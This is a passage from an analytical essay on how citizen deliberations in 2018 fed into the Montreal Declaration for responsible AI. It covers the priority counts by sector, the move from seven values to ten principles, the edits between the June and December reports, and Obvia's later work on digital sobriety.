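That answers the complaint that the stories were wrong, but not the complaint that they left something out. When stories are meant to explore a range of possible futures, an omission matters if the missing future would have raised different questions. The organisers had sorted the stories by sector, and the measures they suggested to participants included certification for a single sector. Such certification suits a diagnostic tool used in hospitals better than a chatbot, which may both write a pupil's essay and give medical advice.

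Many of the issues still apply. Olivier's worry about his health data is relevant to anyone who confides in a chatbot, and teachers with newer tools face the same question about professional independence as AlterEgo's teacher. Digital literacy training, which both tables proposed, is useful whichever system people use, unlike rules for street barriers. Developing measures that don't depend on one device therefore seems a better use of this method.

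### Digital sobriety at Obvia

The winter stories also contained little about AI's own environmental impact. In those that mentioned carbon, AI usually measured it, as in the story about a family with a social score based on its carbon footprint. AI's environmental impact has since become the main subject of Abrassart's work on AI. He and the geographer Stéphane Roche head the research hub on digital sobriety and socio-ecological transition at Obvia.

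Digital sobriety means using digital technology thoughtfully and modestly to reduce its environmental impact. Obvia's *Pourquoi la sobriété numérique ?* (2024), a briefing note the observatory prepared with Abrassart and Roche, contrasts this change in use with ecodesign, Abrassart's older field. Ecodesign isn't enough because people may use a more efficient service so much more that the savings disappear, which is known as the rebound effect. If a data centre halves the energy it needs for each request but people send three times as many requests, it uses 50% more energy.

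The note relies on French projections for 2050, in which strong sobriety would reduce the greenhouse gas emissions of digital technology by 45%. Emissions would rise by 183% if society adopted green technologies without sobriety, and by 372% if it put technological innovation at the centre of everything.

In the hub's chapter of the 2025 status report, for which Abrassart and Roche were responsible, Obvia proposes "eco-digital literacy", roughly the ability to understand and anticipate the environmental and social effects of digital technology, and to invent ways of living with it that respect the planet's limits. According to the chapter, the average person in France has a digital footprint of 434 kg of CO2 equivalent a year. That is more than a fifth of the two-tonne annual budget that would have to cover everything, including food and housing, in 2050. Obvia also warns that people who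 know a lot about a problem but can do little about it may lose interest, which is a good reason to hold workshops on possible actions instead of only handing out figures.

Abrassart's own statements are narrower than this joint work. Nantel reports that he considers participatory foresight a method of choice for complex subjects with uncertain consequences. A diagram from his webinar talk places it at the intersection of codesign and problems that are still unknown. He gave the webinar, on how foresight could help public libraries teach eco-digital literacy, with Marie Martel, his co-author on the 2015 library study. The hub's chapter more tentatively raises the development of such workshops as a question for public policy.

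Obvia planned to hold debates in 2025, some of them in public libraries, on four scenarios for Quebec in 2050, and then to work back to measures that could start in 2025. This is the 2018 method with a longer horizon. The risk of steering participants seems greater, though, because all four scenarios describe forms of digital sobriety, whereas the French study also included futures built on technological growth. Participants can discuss which kind of sobriety they prefer, but those who doubt digital sobriety itself have less material for their argument than sceptics had in 2018.

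The format of Obvia's "AI Trial" seems better suited to such doubts. More than 200 people took part in its first edition, in which a fictional company, WeLive AI, stood trial in Montreal for serious and lasting damage to the environment.

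## What the deliberations changed in the Declaration

In the winter of 2018, each of 45 tables chose two or three priority issues and linked them to the seven values of the preliminary declaration. The team's final report, published in December under the name Déclaration de Montréal (2018), shows how many tables gave priority to each value:

| Value | Education (9 tables) | Courts and policing (8) | Work (5) | Health (12) | Smart city and connected objects (11) | Printed total (45) |
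|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| Autonomy | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| Privacy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
| Well-being | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Justice | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| Democracy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 16 |

The sector figures for justice add up to 23, but the reported total is 21. The same error was in the June interim report, which the team also published as Déclaration de Montréal (2018), and nobody corrected it in December. If the total should be 23, justice ties with well-being. But the education figure may be wrong instead. Both reports name the values that six of the nine education tables treated as priorities, and justice isn't one of them. If only four education tables chose justice, rather than six, the total of 21 is correct.

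### What the counts can show

The team counted tables rather than people, and a table counted towards an issue or a measure only if its members had agreed on the wording. The analysts could quote an idea that one person had written on a Post-it, but they did not count it. This is a reasonable way to summarise group discussions, but it hides how many people at a table cared about an issue. In the December summary, the team writes that a majority of participants considered autonomy a priority, but its data show only that 26 of the 45 tables did.

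The totals add up to about 160, or more than three and a half values per table, even though each table was supposed to choose at most three issues. This was possible because one issue could count towards several values. At the autumn workshop in Paris, for example, one table linked democracy, knowledge and autonomy to the need to prepare citizens for political uses of AI (Déclaration de Montréal, *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018*, 2018). A value may therefore score highly partly because it is broad.

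The ranking also depends on which stories people discussed. Health had twelve tables and work only five, so worries about medical records had more chances to be counted than worries about sharing productivity gains. If each sector had equal weight, justice would rise from near the bottom to second or third place, depending on which of its figures is wrong. Responsibility would still come first and democracy last.

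The tables also put 190 measures on their posters, a little over four each. Laws, training for everyone, and independent people or bodies to oversee AI came up in every sector. The team writes that all tables agreed on these three kinds of measure, but according to its own June figures, 34 tables proposed laws, 29 proposed training and 26 proposed overseers. In education, only one table in nine proposed an overseer.

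Some proposals were bolder than the library course that the car table put on its front page. Participants wanted a right to appeal a computer's decision before a human judge, and a public board to set the prices of connected objects such as smart refrigerators. Participants at one table suggested nationalising AI, which would make computer scientists civil servants. In June, the team also mentioned a moratorium among the legal measures participants had proposed, but the corresponding overview in December does not include it.

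Participants rarely proposed incentives, insurance or contracts, so the team concluded in December that they preferred government by the state. That is plausible, but the format may also have contributed to the lack of such proposals. The team's examples of possible responses to an ethical problem are certification, a new mediator, a form or standard, a public policy and a research programme, none of which is a financial incentive or an insurance scheme. If the participants' booklet gave similar examples, it isn't surprising that few tables thought of either.

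### From seven values to ten principles

The final Declaration has ten principles with 62 numbered clauses between them.

| Principle in 2018 | Clauses | Where most of it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 5 | well-being |
| Respect for autonomy | 6 | autonomy, part of knowledge |
| Protection of privacy and intimacy | 8 | privacy |
| Solidarity | 6 | concerns about human relationships |
| Democratic participation | 10 | democracy, explicability, part of knowledge |
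| Equity | 7 | justice |
| Diversity inclusion | 6 | justice |
| Prudence | 5 | concerns about trust and security |
| Responsibility | 5 | responsibility |
| Sustainable development | 4 | concerns about the environment |

The number of clauses in each principle bears little relation to the priorities of the discussion tables. The democracy principle is the longest, although democracy came last in the count of priorities. Responsibility came first, and its principle is one of the shorter ones.

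**Justice became two principles, diversity and equity.** The team suggested the split in June because participants discussing justice sometimes meant discrimination and the sorting of people into a few standard profiles, and sometimes meant who would get the benefits of AI. The final text, from December, keeps both principles but moves discrimination from diversity to equity, where the clause against it comes first. The diversity principle is mainly about uniform behaviour, filter bubbles and monopolies. The June list of grounds for discrimination included age and mental and physical ability, which the December clause does not name. It lists social, sexual, ethnic, cultural and religious differences, "among others".

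One clause under the diversity principle fairly clearly comes from a workshop on the courts. Participants objected that an algorithm's picture of a person is static, although people can change, and they were ready to make "agency" a principle of the Declaration. It didn't become one, but the drafters wrote that AI systems must avoid fixing people's identities on the basis of their past activities, especially in education, justice and commerce.

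The principle of prudence was new and grew out of discussions about trust, in which participants worried about hacking, unreliable data and people's tendency to believe whatever looks scientific. Under the final version, AI systems must undergo strict tests before they go on the market, and institutions and companies should publish the flaws they find in sectors where these are dangerous. The principle also covers dual use, or research that can serve both good and harmful purposes, which the team had put on its own agenda for the autumn.

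**Environmental sustainability was new too**, although there is little evidence for it from the winter. The environment was one of the twelve categories into which the analysts sorted participants' concerns, but they gave it only one sentence and one quotation, from someone who complained that people forget how much energy it takes to store so much data. *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus* (Gibert, 2018) quotes a similar remark about AI's neglected ecological footprint from the online questionnaire.

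The resulting principle requires "strong" sustainability, a specialist's distinction meaning that society may not make up for lost natural resources with manufactured capital. The glossary also defines the rebound effect, a term that none of the ten principles uses. Abrassart is a likely source for both, since he had worked on ecodesign for years and belonged to the drafting team, but the credits don't attribute clauses to individuals.

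Explicability means that people can understand an algorithm's decision and act on it. The team called this idea transparency in June and explicability or justifiability in December. The December summary lists it among the issues that led to new principles or themes, but the Declaration covers it under democratic participation rather than in a principle of its own. Under that principle, AI systems that affect people's lives must be intelligible to their designers, and the systems' decisions should be justifiable in language that users and those affected can understand.

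Two objections from the winter seem to have influenced these clauses. One participant asked why an algorithm should be more transparent than a judge, and in the final text the drafters ask for the kind of justification we would demand from a human making the same decision. Others warned that openness could help hackers, and the drafters require public authorities to open the code of their decision algorithms to everyone, except where misuse is likely and would be seriously dangerous.

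The final Declaration dropped the heading for knowledge, although more tables had chosen knowledge than democracy. It moved digital literacy and critical thinking to autonomy, access to knowledge and digital tools to equity, and open AI research to democratic participation. In discussing knowledge, participants had also worried that teachers and doctors who relied on AI would lose their expertise, and no clause deals directly with this.

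Gibert's headings seem to preserve an earlier draft of the list. He puts the new principles in brackets beside the seven old values. Six of the seven bracketed names (environment, prudence, equity, solidarity, diversity and intimacy) correspond to principles in the final text. The seventh, "publicity", is not the name of a principle there. In political philosophy, publicity means roughly that those who exercise power must be open about their reasons. Gibert places it beside both knowledge and democracy. If it was a working name for what became democratic participation, that would explain why explicability and part of knowledge ended up under that principle.

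### Where solidarity came from

The origin of solidarity, one of the Declaration's ten principles, is harder to trace. The team did not suggest it in June, and the December summary doesn't include it among the issues that led to new principles.

Much of its content goes back to the winter deliberations. Participants were worried about medicine without a bond between doctor and patient, courts without empathy, and growing loneliness. In June the team discussed these worries in a section on relations between humans and AI, and partly under well-being. Two clauses on solidarity match them closely. Under one, AI should not replace people in tasks that need a good human relationship. Under the other, health systems should consider how much relationships with staff and family matter to patients. The conversation about cooking and the "touch of love" at the Maison d'Haïti also relates to these clauses.

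The later consultations explain less of what changed in the Declaration. The 26 participants in Paris prioritized issues that included discrimination and the sharing of resources, but none that mentioned solidarity by name. The team writes that the autumn activities, which also included a policy-writing exercise for graduate students, contributed to the recommendations.

The online questionnaire had 35 questions and 83 respondents, several of whom knew a lot about AI. One question was whether we should worry if people prefer the company of AI to that of humans or animals. Gibert found no clear tendency in the answers. Some respondents feared isolation, others thought AI could be good company for people who are alone, and one replied that it was none of the organisers' business.

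This question belonged to autonomy, but Gibert's headings list solidarity under justice. That placement better suits another clause of the principle, which says that AI should help society pool individual and collective risks, as insurance does. The principle therefore covers solidarity both as human bonds and as shared risk. Participants probably supplied most of the concern about human bonds. The drafters seem more likely to have chosen the name and added risk-sharing to those bonds. A further clause, against encouraging cruelty to robots that look and act like people or animals, has no obvious precedent in the June results.

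### What changed between June and December

The two reports' summaries describe the same winter workshops, so differences between them show how the team edited its account of what citizens had said.

In the June summary, a large majority of participants want to prevent monopolies and even to limit the influence of companies through "more coercive" and legalistic measures. In the December summary, they want to limit the influence of large companies, but no measures are specified. Most participants in the June summary also say that the final decision must remain with a human, whatever the application. In the December summary, this applies "when fundamental interests are at stake".

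The body of the December report includes the citizens' wish for coercive measures, almost word for word, and their demand for a human decision, without the qualification. It also gives examples of the decisions participants had in mind: a court judgment, a hiring decision and a medical diagnosis. The team therefore didn't hide these demands, though someone who read only the summaries might suspect that it had toned them down.

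The qualification about fundamental interests appears in the summary as the participants' opinion, but it probably came from the Declaration itself. Under responsibility, the drafters say that a human should make the final decision when it affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation. This limit is sensible, since few people want a human to approve every decision a spam filter makes.

The summary's omission of "coercive" matters more, because a minister with ten minutes will read the summary and is unlikely to reach page 110. The Declaration's own clause on monopolies requires only that the supply of AI systems be diverse enough to prevent them, and doesn't specify how a government should make that happen.

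### Did citizens shape the text?

One reading of this history is that citizens shaped the Declaration by finding gaps in the experts' seven values, which the experts then filled. Another is that researchers listened to several hundred people and picked what they could use.

Dilhac and Abrassart explain that, in choosing the principles, the team tried to understand the expectations people had expressed, cover the priority issues, balance the values and keep the whole coherent. They deny that the Declaration is a mere transcript of the workshops and add that no formula exists for choosing the principles.

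Even so, balance and coherence give the drafters a lot of room. Déclaration de Montréal credits the writing to eighteen people, four more than the team list on the project's website, and nearly all of them are academics. Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine raised the problem during the consultation. In one of the fifteen written submissions the team had received by June, they warned that the Declaration could become technocratic rather than truly democratic.

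The best evidence for the citizens' influence is that two clauses, one on fixed identities and one on justifying decisions as a human would, resemble particular remarks from the tables. Under the responsibility principle, AI must also not contribute to the *déresponsabilisation* of human beings, meaning roughly that people stop taking responsibility. Participants used the same word about teachers who might defer to a machine's diagnosis. Jean-Claude Ravet, the editor of the magazine *Relations*, used it in his written submission too.

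The broad additions are weaker evidence that the deliberations changed the text. Dilhac and Abrassart observe that their guidelines were converging with those of bodies such as the Royal Society and the European Commission's expert groups. Experts talking among themselves might well have added prudence and sustainability without consulting citizens. Even a close match between a participant's remark and a clause shows only that the remark came first. To show that the deliberations caused the changes, the team would have had to publish its successive drafts and a reason for each change.

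What the drafters left out also suggests that they were selective. Autonomy was the second most frequent priority, and the team describes participants as wanting a double freedom: to follow their own choice against an AI system's advice, and to refuse to use such systems without being shut out of society. The closest clause gives people a right to disconnect in their private lives. That doesn't help someone who can only apply for a job through an algorithm, as in one of the winter stories.

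Sometimes the public and the drafters agreed, so it is impossible to tell who influenced whom. A very large majority of the online respondents rejected autonomous weapons that kill people, though one respondent asked why a weapon shouldn't decide if it could decide better than a human. The Declaration reserves the decision to kill for human beings, but the drafters may have held that view before anyone answered.

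The citizens probably had more influence on particular clauses than on the list of principles. They supplied worries, examples and some wording, and the researchers decided which of these warranted a principle.

### From principles to policy

The team considered making recommendations as important as refining the principles. It observed that such reports are too often forgotten as soon as they are published, and it wanted to maintain the public momentum of the workshops. In June it announced three priority areas: digital literacy, diversity and inclusion, and social change. By December it had added algorithmic governance and replaced social change with ecological transition, for a total of four. The environment therefore became more prominent in the recommendations, as it had in the principles.

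The team offers the Declaration to any person, organisation or company that wants to develop AI responsibly, and to political leaders, but it directs the recommendations mainly at those who develop AI in Quebec and Canada. Some recommendations need new laws, while others are for professional orders to revise their codes of ethics or for companies to adopt new rules. The Declaration has no legal force, although the team says that others can translate its principles into political and legal language.

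People began to use the text before it was finished. In February 2018, the management school of the Université du Québec à Montréal held an evening where seven researchers each discussed one of the seven values. The same month, Université de Montréal set up Perspective, a group of graduate students who write reports on AI for public decision-makers. Its first projects followed the Declaration. Later projects also adopted the method, including the 2020 UNESCO consultation and the toolkit for Quebec's schools and colleges.

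Dilhac and Abrassart considered the ten principles open to revision. They estimated that major innovations in AI arrived every two to five years, and they wanted a permanent institution to organise new deliberations and revise the text. By that estimate, the first revision would have been due between 2020 and 2023.
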